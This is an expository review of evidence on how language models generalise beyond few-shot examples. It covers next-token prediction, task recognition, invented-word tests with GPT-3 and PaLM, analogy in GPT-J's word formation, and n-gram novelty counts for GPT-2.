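# What pretraining contributes to few-shot prompting: evidence that language models generalise beyond their examples, and its limits

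## What pretraining and few-shot prompting are, and what is claimed about them

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word in a text is. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, in which they run a neural network over a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. Researchers call this stage unsupervised because nobody labels the text for a particular task. Few-shot prompting happens after pretraining and changes no weights. The user gives the model an input, called a prompt, containing a few worked examples of a task and one unfinished example, which the model then continues.

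Large models often continue few-shot prompts well, writing fluent sentences that appear neither in the examples nor, apparently, in the pretraining data. The usual explanation is that pretraining gave the model a general knowledge of language, which the examples merely direct. That is plausible, but several explanations that assume less general knowledge fit the same behaviour.

### Next-token prediction

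Models handle text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced GPT-2, a model from the company OpenAI with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They treat the probability of a text of n tokens as a product:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For "I ate the purple berries", the model estimates how likely a text is to start with "I", then how likely "ate" is after "I", and so on. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats.

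A language model may need skills such as translation to predict text well. The GPT-2 training data came from 45 million web links that Reddit users had posted, and Radford and colleagues found people translating in passing on some of those pages. For example, a news item quotes a politician's French sentence, adds "which translates as", and gives the English. A model that can translate will predict the end of that passage better than one that cannot. Radford and colleagues therefore conjectured that a large enough model would learn whatever tasks its text happens to demonstrate. They also had a formal argument. Suppose someone writes a translation exercise as one string, with an instruction, an English text and its French version. Supervised training scores the model only on the French part, while pretraining scores it on the whole string. Weights that predict the whole string as well as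 possible also predict the French part as well as possible, so an ideal solution to pretraining also solves the supervised problem. Training may not get near that ideal in practice, and in their preliminary experiments learning this way was much slower than supervised learning.

### A base model and a prompt

A model straight from pretraining is called a base model. Companies usually train it further, on examples of instructions and good answers, before releasing it to the public as a chatbot. Even a little of this later training can change what a model does on demand. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which base models struggled to write deliberately ungrammatical sentences. The ability seemed to appear after further training on a small set of instructions that contained no grammar judgements. Base models are therefore better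 for studying what pretraining contributes, because their abilities can come only from the training data and the prompt.

GPT-3, the model that made few-shot prompting famous, was such a base model, with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it as many worked examples, or demonstrations, as would fit in a window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. Any improvement that comes from the prompt rather than from a change in the weights is called in-context learning.

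In one of their tests GPT-3 had to correct faulty English. Cut down to a single demonstration, and with shorter labels, the prompt looks like this:

```
Faulty: I eated the purple berries.
Corrected: I ate the purple berries.
Faulty: Mary arranged for, in St. Louis, John to rent a house cheap.
Corrected:
```

The first two lines are the demonstration. The last label has nothing after it, and the most likely continuation is a corrected version of the sentence about Mary. After a longer prompt in the same format, GPT-3 wrote "Mary arranged for John to rent a house in St. Louis." This fixes the word order but drops "cheap", which changes the meaning, as Brown and colleagues point out. The demonstration only corrects a past tense, and none of the other corrections in the longer prompt moves a misplaced phrase, so the model must have learned to do that from something else.

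### The argument from fluency

Set out in steps, the case for pretraining runs as follows.

1. The prompt holds far too little text to teach anyone English.
2. The output is fluent English, and its wording differs from that of the demonstrations.
3. So the fluency came from pretraining.

There is good evidence for step 1. The prompt above has 26 words, and even a prompt that filled GPT-3's whole window would have at most about 2,000. Researchers have measured how much text a network needs to learn English grammar from nothing, often with a test named BLiMP. It contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one small point, such as subject-verb agreement, and a model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on between one million and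 about 30 billion words, and found most of the improvement on this test between one million and 100 million. At 100 million words the models were within nine percentage points of human accuracy. Later models have learned more from small amounts of text, but they still needed far more than a prompt can hold. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews a series of competitions for small-data models, in which the best entry scored 0.81 on BLiMP after 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. People score 0.96 when researchers pool their answers. Forming questions correctly was harder still, and models of the GPT-2 type hardly beat chance on it with training sets of up to 50 million words.

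A full GPT-3 prompt is thus about one five-thousandth of an amount of text that still leaves a network short of human grammar. (Later models accept much longer prompts, so the sum applies to prompts of the ordinary few-shot size.)

In one sense, the conclusion needs no experiment. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and a network with random weights would answer the prompt about Mary with random tokens. Anything a model does with a prompt, even plain copying, therefore depends on weights set by training. But this does not show what those weights contain. They could encode a general command of English, many memorised passages, an ability to rearrange the text in the prompt, or familiarity with exercises that put a bad sentence before a good one.

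### Language, facts and tasks

"Knowledge from pretraining" can mean three things: knowledge of how the language works, facts about the world, and knowledge of how to do particular tasks. Correcting the sentence about Mary takes knowledge of English word order and some grasp of what correcting is, but no facts. Trivia questions mainly take facts. On a trivia benchmark, with no reference text, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one demonstration and 71.2% after several. The demonstrations do not normally contain the answer to a new question, so pretraining must have supplied nearly all the facts. Several demonstrations added about seven percentage points, perhaps by showing what form an answer should take.

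Models also acquire the three kinds of knowledge at different rates. Zhang and colleagues estimated that models made 90% of their gains in representing sentence structure within about 10 million words of training. Scores on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to barely improved until somewhere between one billion and 30 billion words, and on most of five broader language-understanding tasks the fastest gains came after the first billion. These models learned to fill in missing words, not to predict the next one, and they needed extra training with labelled examples for the broader tasks. The figures therefore do not carry over exactly to few-shot prompting, but the gap in scale is large enough to matter. Fluent grammar takes the least training text to learn, and a model that has it may still lack the facts or the skill that a task needs.

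### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to generalisation is memorisation, in which the model reproduces a passage it saw in training. Researchers can check for this by searching the training data for the output. But finding a short sentence such as "The patient died" is weak evidence of copying, because anyone might write it. If the exact wording is absent, the data may still contain the same sentence with other nouns, or the same thought in other words. Calling an output novel therefore means little without specifying whether its exact wording, sentence structure or meaning is new. Two kinds of experiment avoid the search. Researchers can delete the suspect passages, train the model again and see whether the ability survives, which is called ablation. Or they can test the model with a word they have just made up, which no training passage can contain; GPT-3 wrote plausible sentences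 with such words. Memorisation can also affect test scores if the training data contain benchmark questions, a problem called contamination, which Brown and colleagues checked for in their own data.

The model might instead be piecing its output together from the prompt. For example, every word of GPT-3's corrected sentence about Mary appears in the faulty one, though copying would not explain their new order. A cleaner test counts the runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that the output and prompt share, then replaces the demonstrations with others on a different subject. If the model is only reusing pieces of the prompt, the material in its output will change with the prompt, and the output will never contain a fitting word that the prompt lacks.

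The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the model recognises a familiar task, because this could be true even if the sentences are new. The web is full of language exercises and style guides that set wrong sentences beside right ones. The model would have seen the task of correction many times in pretraining, and the examples in the prompt would only indicate which task to perform. Researchers can test this by pairing the inputs in the examples with the wrong answers. If the model does about as well as before, the examples were serving to identify the task. If the model can follow a rule that appears nowhere in its training data, recognition cannot fully explain its performance.

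None of these explanations excludes the others. One output may contain a remembered phrase, a name from the prompt and a clause nobody has written before, so the useful experiments measure how much of the behaviour each explanation accounts for.

The best-known objection to the idea that language models have general knowledge comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. They argue that readers supply the coherence they find in the result.

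That objection makes two claims that need different evidence. Comparing outputs with the training data can show how much stitching goes on, but it cannot settle the claim about meaning. Bender and colleagues hold that text alone contains only form, so on their view even a completely original sentence would be as meaningless as a copied one. Lupyan rejects that standard, arguing that competent use is what counts and that the success of these models shows a general-purpose network can learn a language by prediction.

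### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues left open which explanation was right for GPT-3. Their limitations section describes a spectrum. At one end, the training data contain demonstrations of exactly the kind used in the test. Further along, the model recognises a task it has met in another format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". They suspected that GPT-3's position varied from task to task. They thought unscrambling words and using invented words were especially likely to be learned anew, whereas translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", though possibly from text that looks nothing like the test. The stray French sentences in the web pages GPT-2 was trained on are an example of such text.

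Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the two ends of the spectrum into definitions. Task recognition means identifying a task from the demonstrations and then applying what pretraining already supplied. A model that relies on it alone needs to see what the inputs look like and what the labels look like, but not which label belongs to which input. In their notation, with demonstration inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the prediction y for a new input x then satisfies

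p(y | x, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

so the pairing drops out. Task learning means working out from the pairs a mapping that the model did not meet in pretraining, and there the pairing is everything.

To separate the two, they tested GPT-3 and two other model families on 16 classification datasets, for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. In one condition they gave the demonstrations random labels, so the models could rely only on recognition. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about ten points after eight such examples, but accuracy stayed roughly flat with larger models or more demonstrations. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters and shuffled the assignment for every prompt. Small models did badly, but large ones improved steadily with more demonstrations, and with 16 the biggest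 GPT-3 model matched its accuracy on the ordinary labels.

This is good evidence that large models of that period used the pairs, but it is less clear how new the mapping was. A model that sorts reviews under "0" and "1" has to learn what the digits stand for, but it can still use a distinction between praise and complaint that it learned in pretraining. Pan and colleagues concede that what they measured might be an advanced form of recognition. Their tasks also called for a single label, which is very different from writing a sentence. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete, and that few-shot performance is worse when the competition is stronger.

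*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model is trained on just sixteen hidden rules, each a way of turning five numbers into one. The model has to infer from a few examples which rule applies. Recognising the rule is the best possible strategy in training, since every training prompt uses one of the sixteen. Yet partway through training the model approximates a general method that extends to rules outside the set, and it memorises the sixteen only later. A training objective that favours recognition can therefore still produce something more general along the way, at least in a very small system.

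The theory is less developed for large models. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, observe that existing accounts mostly explain few-shot prompting as the model identifying a task that pretraining already covered. Their framework also allows for tasks that pretraining did not cover, as long as they break down into steps that it did cover.

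## Models given invented words: GPT-3 and GPT-J

Invented words cannot appear in any training passage, so testing a model with them rules out one kind of memorisation. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 such a test in 2020. The test produced only five sentences, few enough to trace by hand.

### Where GPT-3's sentences came from

The prompt opened with a human-written demonstration that defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and then used the word in a sentence: "We were traveling in Africa and we saw these very cute whatpus." The researchers then supplied one new definition at a time, and GPT-3 wrote the example sentence. Each definition and sentence stayed in the prompt, so for later words GPT-3 could draw on its own earlier sentences as well as the demonstration.

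The first definition was that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 wrote about a game of tag with a little sister, who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The verb "do" comes from the definition, and the ending follows the demonstration, which also closes with "these", an adjective and a plural invented word. The game of tag, the little sister and her excitement come from neither. They suit the definition, since an excited child might well jump up and down, but nothing in the prompt connects jumping with children or games, so GPT-3 can only have got that connection from pretraining. Some of the wording may also be memorised, because "playing tag with my little sister" is an ordinary phrase that many people must have written.

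The next word, "yalubalu", meant a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin. In GPT-3's sentence, the speaker is on a trip to Africa, tries a yalubalu grown in a garden there, and finds it delicious. The definition doesn't mention Africa, so the trip almost certainly comes from the sentence about whatpus. The garden and the taste are new, and both suit a vegetable.

GPT-3 also reused its own phrasing. It wrote "a Burringo that my father drives to work every day" for a fast car and "a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift" for a Japanese musical instrument. It kept the sentence pattern but changed the content to fit each object, so the father drives the car and the speaker loves to play the instrument at home.

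GPT-3 did less well with the last word, "screeg", which means to swing a sword at something. It wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", after which everyone goes out for ice cream. Most English speakers would spell the past tense "screeged". The definition also gives the verb a direct object, so the fighters should screeg each other, without "at", which GPT-3 probably took from "swing a sword at it". Brown and colleagues call the spelling plausible and the usage slightly awkward, and suggest that the sentence could describe a toy sword fight.

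Copying alone would not produce these slips. No invented word earlier in the prompt had a past-tense ending, so GPT-3 must have taken the ending from its knowledge of English. The extra h may come from verbs such as "laughed" and "sighed", but one misspelling is not enough to establish that.

Brown and colleagues left out no outputs and retried no prompts, so the five sentences were not cherry-picked. They are still weak evidence, because all five come from one sitting, only the researchers judged them, and the researchers report no search of the training data for the invented words or the phrases around them. The task may also have been familiar, since dictionaries and vocabulary exercises put a definition before an example sentence. GPT-3 could have recognised this format and needed to learn only the word.

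### Invented words with right answers

Two years later, *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) introduced a scored test. The researchers started from puzzles in which a single word decides what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The researchers replaced the deciding word with an invented one, such as "plested", and added a dictionary definition of it. They made 496 such items from two collections of puzzles, Winograd and the larger WinoGrande. To get a model's answer, they put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave to the rest of the text. Guessing would score 50%.

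The best model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights. Its percentage scores with five demonstrations are below, alongside people's scores.

| Condition | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, real word | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Invented word with a synonym | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| Invented word with a definition | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| Familiar word with a new definition | 75.6 | 60.4 |
| Invented word, no explanation | 52.0 | 51.9 |
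| People, invented word with a definition | 91.7 | 83.3 |

Without a definition of the invented word, PaLM did no better than guessing, so the definition in the prompt must have supplied the meaning. With a definition it scored well above chance, but about 17 points below its results on the original sentences. The largest GPT-3 model reached 72.9% and 61.3%, and the smaller ones stayed close to chance. Demonstrations raised PaLM's score on the Winograd items by 13 points, from 65.9% with none. Since each demonstration defined a different word, this gain must come from seeing how the task worked.

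PaLM did better on the Winograd items with the definition after the sentence than before it (78.6% against 72.2%). In that order the model only rates how well the definition fits the sentence, rather than using the definition to read it, which is less like learning a word than the scores suggest. Memorisation may also have raised the scores on the original sentences. Brown and colleagues found 132 Winograd puzzles in GPT-3's training data, although leaving out the suspect items lowered its score by only 2.6%. Memorisation should not have helped with the invented words, because each puzzle has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer.

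Eisenschlos and colleagues note that because they took their definitions from existing English words, a model could solve an item by working out that "plest" means "fear" and then treating it as "fear". To test this, they wrote twenty extra items with definitions that have no one-word English equivalent, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time (in Spanish, *estrenar*). PaLM scored 76% on these and GPT-3 68%, close to their scores on the original items. Substituting a known word therefore probably doesn't fully explain the results, though twenty items is a small sample.

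Both models are weak by today's standards, and newer ones do almost perfectly on simple tests of this kind. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash sorted invented words into grammatical classes. They had to separate adjectives that behave like "asleep", which English speakers seldom put before a noun, from ordinary adjectives, and verbs of giving from verbs of moving something along. With twenty words in each class, every model scored at least 90%, and all three classified every verb correctly. However, the paper's broader finding, given in its title, is that models "do not preempt". Preemption is the linguists' term for avoiding a form because speakers regularly use another in its place.

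Models still struggle with familiar words that have been given new meanings, as PaLM did. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) asked three language models multiple-choice questions with and without the definition that the answer depended on. Supplying the definition fixed most errors on invented vocabulary but only about half of those on real contracts, and the words that caused the most errors were familiar ones that a document had redefined. *KoAGE* (2026) found something similar when it asked models to identify how recent Korean words had been formed. A definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words coined after the models' training data ended but by only 3.3 points for words coined before, and with definitions the models were more accurate on the newer words.

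That pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they have stored. A model can use the meaning given in the prompt, though what it learned in pretraining sometimes interferes.

### What the letters of a word convey

The invented words given to GPT-3 all came with definitions. People can also guess at a word's meaning from its form alone. English speakers, for example, associate the "gl" in "glitter" and "glow" with shining things. If pretraining gives a model general knowledge of a language, that knowledge might include these faint regularities too.

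*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Italian using two earlier experiments, each with 50 items and 60 native speakers. In one, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word, such as *troganerio*, and chose between two real ones. Chen and colleagues gave the same items to five models and counted how often each model's choice matched an individual participant's. They compared the models with fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by adding up what it has learned about the overlapping letter sequences in it.

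When both options were invented, fastText agreed with people 66.3% of the time. The language models scored between 48.5% and 58.8%, and only Minerva, a small model trained mainly on Italian, had a result reliably better than chance. That result fell close to chance when the researchers used only the items that every model had answered properly. When the options were real words, four of the five models beat chance under at least one of the two prompts. The best, GPT-4o, reached 59.7%, against 58.1% for fastText.

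The gap in the first experiment is larger than it looks, because people often disagreed with each other. The average item divided them about as evenly as a 71–29 split, so no program could have matched individuals much more than 70% of the time. The models' answers also varied between runs. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on just 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were decided by a coin toss.

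One reason may be the way models divide text into tokens. Chen and colleagues show that GPT-4o receives the invented word *mesetta* as "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is a real Italian ending for small things. It receives *silargloipe* as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which gives a clue to the word's meaning. Another possibility is that models trained mostly on English have seen too little Italian.

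The comparison favours fastText, because the original experiments used it to decide which option counted as related. The test also had only fifty items, all in one language, and the models were chatbots trained further after pretraining, so the result does not isolate what pretraining contributes. Studies of sound give similar but less clear results. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight speech models on links between sound and shape, and the best reached barely half the level that human agreement would allow. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) did find some sensitivity, with models beating the baseline on 68.4% of the dimensions of meaning it tested with constructed words.

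So models rely mostly on the definition or the surrounding sentence for the meaning of a new word. A word's form is much more informative about its grammatical endings than about its meaning.

### Rules or analogy

Linguists usually study word endings with the wug test, in which someone who has just heard of one "wug" has to say what two are called. Because "wug" appeared in GPT-2's training data, researchers now need new words for the test. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a version in several languages, with 30 invented words in each test. Models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, presumably because widely spoken languages supply more text. The researchers made each invented word by changing the first consonant of a real one, so a model could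 find the right ending either by applying a general rule or by treating the word like the real word it resembles.

Even GPT-2 coined words unprompted, so models can clearly form new ones, but how they do so is an open question. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, investigated whether models use rules or resemblance to known words by looking at how English makes nouns from adjectives. Some adjectives take -ity (available, availability) and others take -ness (selfish, selfishness). The researchers mainly studied GPT-J, a model with six billion weights whose training data, the Pile, are public. This let them confirm that the Pile contained none of their invented adjectives and neither of the two nouns that each could form, a check that Brown and colleagues did not make.

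The choice of endings matters because a rule and a comparison with remembered words often predict the same noun. For the invented adjective "friquish", both give "friquishness", since the Pile contains 1,502 nouns in -ishness and none in -ishity. Other endings vary. Adjectives in -ive form 4,508 different nouns with -ity and 2,438 with -ness, while those in -ous form 1,372 and 2,450. Hofmann and colleagues made 50 invented adjectives for each of two regular endings (-able and -ish) and two variable ones (-ive and -ous). For each adjective, they compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, averaging over 12 prompts. None of the prompts contained a worked example, so GPT-J's preferences had to come from pretraining.

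Next they fitted two much simpler programs to the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. One of them learns rules. It compares pairs of words, extracts what they have in common, and merges the results into broader and broader rules, each with a record of how reliable it is. For a new adjective it applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other program has no rules at all. It stores the words and compares a new adjective with all of them:

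score(-ness) = Σ n(w) × similarity(new adjective, w)

The sum runs over the stored adjectives w that take -ness. The program computes the same sum for -ity and chooses the suffix with the higher score. Hofmann and colleagues ran each program once counting each distinct noun a single time, so n(w) is always 1, and once counting every occurrence, so n(w) is the number of times the noun appears in the Pile. The table gives the percentage of invented adjectives for which each program chose the same noun as GPT-J.

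| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Similarity, each word once | Similarity, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

As expected, the regular endings do not separate the programs. On the variable ones, the best match is the similarity program that counts every occurrence. For example, given the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program chooses "pepulativity" because it has a reliable rule that words in -tive take -ity. Counting each word once also favours -ity, since 88 nouns from adjectives in -lative take it and only 27 take -ness. But one of the closest real words is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. When every occurrence counts, this word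 and others like it outweigh the rest, so the program chooses "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did.

Counting occurrences probably fits the models' behaviour because pretraining adjusts the weights every time a word comes up, so a common word affects them more than a rare one. When the model chooses an ending for a new word, the words most like it then influence the choice in proportion to how often the model has seen them.

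The margins are modest, however. For -ous the advantage over all three alternatives is statistically significant, but for -ive the lead over the rule program that counts occurrences could be due to chance. Even the best program gives a different answer from GPT-J for about three adjectives in ten.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J might use a rule for regular endings and analogy only for less regular ones. If it did, how often it had seen a particular regular noun should not matter, because a rule would generate the noun afresh each time. They took real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. For all ten endings they examined and with every prompt, the preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for those that occur ten times or fewer. The effect was smallest where nearly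 all similar words agree and largest where they conflict, as expected if GPT-J uses analogy. With one prompt, GPT-J also preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", two mistakes that a rule would exclude, although the Pile has no noun in -ishity.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-J does not form these nouns by rule. Their comparison of outputs may not support so strong a conclusion, because they tested only one rule-learning program and a different design might also be sensitive to frequency. A safer conclusion is that GPT-J's choices depend on particular words it has stored, even when the pattern looks perfectly regular.

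"Pepulativeness" occurs nowhere in GPT-J's training data, yet GPT-J apparently produced it because it had memorised "manipulativeness". A model can therefore use memorised text to produce something new, and evidence that it has memorised much of its training data does not by itself count against its ability to do so. The same may be true of GPT-3's sentence about farduddles, which nobody had written before but which could have reused a memorised phrase about a little sister.

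People also seem to form new words by analogy, but unlike these models, they appear to set aside how often they have met each existing word. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the same adjectives. The similarity program that counts each word once matched the majority choice most often, on 76% of the -ive words and 64% of the -ous words. GPT-J matched it on 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. The human baseline is shaky because the participants hardly agreed with one another on these endings. The researchers also had to ask GPT-4 directly instead of measuring its probabilities. Still, there is no sign that a bigger model behaved more like a person here.

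### Beyond analogy

Resemblance to stored words may explain less in parts of language other than word endings. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) looked at questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. The researchers built a program that answers by analogy with known combinations and tested it on adjective-noun pairs that were rare or apparently new. On the new pairs, it did worse than the best language model in an earlier study. The researchers take this as evidence that the language model combines the meanings of the adjective and the noun, at least in part, rather than relying only on similar phrases.

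Sentence structure also seems to be less tied to particular words. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) gave six open models ten sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, then a new sentence to judge. When they replaced every English word with an invented one, the models' accuracy fell closer to chance. But when they located the 1% of internal units that mattered most for judging real English and disabled them, accuracy on the invented sentences with English structure also fell significantly. So at least some of what a model uses to judge English word order also works on words it has never seen. However, they made the ungrammatical versions of these sentences by swapping the last two words, and the examples in the prompt used the same invented vocabulary, so a model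 could have learned from the prompt which words should not come last.

The most direct evidence for a general pattern concerns the choice between "a" and "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested three models using a token absent from each model's training data, so they could not have memorised which article goes with it. The study gave the token an artificial internal representation, statistically similar to those of real words, and varied it along a direction related to sound. Each model was then asked to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a", followed by the token. Moving along that direction strongly shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all three models, on average over 500 artificial words.

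A direction that sorts words by their opening sound can be described as a rule, and it also measures how similar words are in that respect. A new word that lies close to "apple" and "orange" along it will take "an" as they do. In a network, following a rule and comparing with remembered words may therefore differ only in degree. Hofmann and colleagues describe GPT-J's choice of endings in much the same way, with rule-like behaviour at one end of a scale, where all the similar words take the same ending.

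## Counting copied phrases in text by GPT-2 and Pythia

Models write mostly ordinary words, so tests with invented words don't show how much of their output is copied. One large study searched the training data for every phrase that GPT-2 and three smaller models wrote. A later study did the same for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, the public dataset also used to train GPT-J.

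### Two measures of copying

The first measure is n-gram novelty, the share of n-token runs in the output, for a chosen length n, that do not occur in the training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, explain it with a toy case where each character is a token. The training text is "hello$world$", with the dollar sign marking the end of a document, and the output is "lloyd".

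| n | Runs in the output | Runs absent from the training text | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

Novelty rises with n, because a copy of a long run also contains copies of all the shorter runs inside it.

The second measure gives each output token the length of the longest run ending at that token that also occurs in the training text. Merrill and colleagues call this the non-novel suffix length. In "lloyd", the first l scores 1. The second scores 2 because "ll" occurs in "hello", and the o scores 3 because "llo" does too. The y scores 0 because the training text has no y. The d scores 1 because "d" occurs in "world" but "yd" occurs nowhere. The mean length is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The mean describes typical copying but could hide a single long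 copied passage, which the maximum picks up.

These lengths are also enough to work out novelty, because a run of n tokens is new exactly when the length at its last token is less than n. In the toy case, the last four tokens have lengths 2, 3, 0 and 1. Two of these are below 2, so two of the four pairs ending at those tokens are new.

Neither measure means much without a baseline, because anyone who writes English will repeat runs like "at the end of the", and a book title or a licence has to appear word for word. The baseline should be text of the same sort that people wrote and that the model did not train on. If the model's output is as novel as the baseline, the model is copying no more than a person does by accident. But if some of the human text is already in the training data, people will seem to copy a lot and the model will look original by comparison.

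### GPT-2 and three Wikipedia models

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad count of copied phrases in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, using a set of tests they named RAVEN. Three of their models were trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia but differed in design. One was a Transformer, the design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 use. Another was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The third, Transformer-XL, combines the two approaches. The fourth model was the largest GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages.

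McCoy and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from text they had held out of training. Each prompt was about 512 words of running text, and the model wrote roughly 1,000 more. The program chose each token from the 40 that the model rated most likely, as GPT-2's developers had done. The baseline was the text that followed each prompt in the original document. The researchers counted a phrase as copied if it occurred in the training data or earlier in the same document, including the prompt. Counting only phrases found in the training data made little difference to the results.

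Short phrases were new less often in the models' output than in human text. In the Wikipedia models' output, 2% to 3% of two-word phrases and 17% to 22% of three-word phrases were new, compared with 6% and 31% in the human text. But most phrases of five words or more were new in every model's output, and phrases longer than six words were new more often in the models' output than in the human text. Fewer than 5% of ten-word phrases were copies.

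A model could reach these scores by remembering whole sentences and changing the nouns. To test for that, McCoy and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical tree of a sentence. They removed the words from each tree and looked for the same structure in the training data. They also looked at pairs of grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The table shows how much of each was new.

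| Text | Whole-sentence structures | Related word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People, Wikipedia | 82% | 13% |
| LSTM | 87% | 7% |
| Transformer | 85% | 8% |
| Transformer-XL | 83% | 7% |
| People, web | 65% | 5% |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 3% |

A model that only filled in remembered templates would score close to zero in the middle column, and all four match or beat the human text. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a sentence of any length has so many possible trees that people also produce new ones most of the time. The right-hand column shows where the models do fall behind. They put two words into a new relation only about half as often as people do. Parsers make mistakes, particularly on unusual sentences, so McCoy and colleagues checked examples by hand and dropped three of their seven measures as too unreliable. (A 2021 preprint by McCoy and colleagues gives lower figures, such as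 74% for Transformer-XL's sentence structures.)

Models that write mostly new text can still copy long passages. In several cases, GPT-2's entire response to a prompt, over 1,000 words, was in its training data. All four models sometimes copied runs of 100 words or more, probably because those runs were repeated in the training data. For example, Wikipedia has 159 articles on individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing contest, and they share many sentences. One 100-word run that all three Wikipedia models produced occurs 56 times in their training set. The long copied runs appeared there more than ten times on average, while a randomly chosen run of that length typically appears once.

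Novelty also depends on how the program picks tokens. Every change that made the text more novel also lowered its quality, measured by how well another language model could predict it. When the program picked only from GPT-2's likeliest tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, the text was close to the human text on both novelty and predictability. The Wikipedia models' text was never close on both, perhaps because they had far less training text.

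### GPT-2's new words

GPT-2 builds words from smaller tokens, so it can write words that its training data do not contain. About two in every thousand words in its output were new, the same rate as in the human text. McCoy and colleagues examined these words by hand.

| Judgement of the new word | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 96% | 99% |
| Grammatical in its sentence | 94% | 97% |
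| Meaning clearly suits the context | 21% | 33% |
| Meaning may suit the context | 59% | 64% |
| Meaning probably or clearly unsuitable | 12% | 0.3% |

GPT-2 handles the form of new words nearly as well as people do. It chose the right plural ending for 72 of 74 new nouns (one error was "SQLes") and the right verb form in 25 of the 26 cases where a verb had to agree with a new plural. Like human writers, it also tended to put new words in quotation marks, doing so about thirteen times as often as for words in general.

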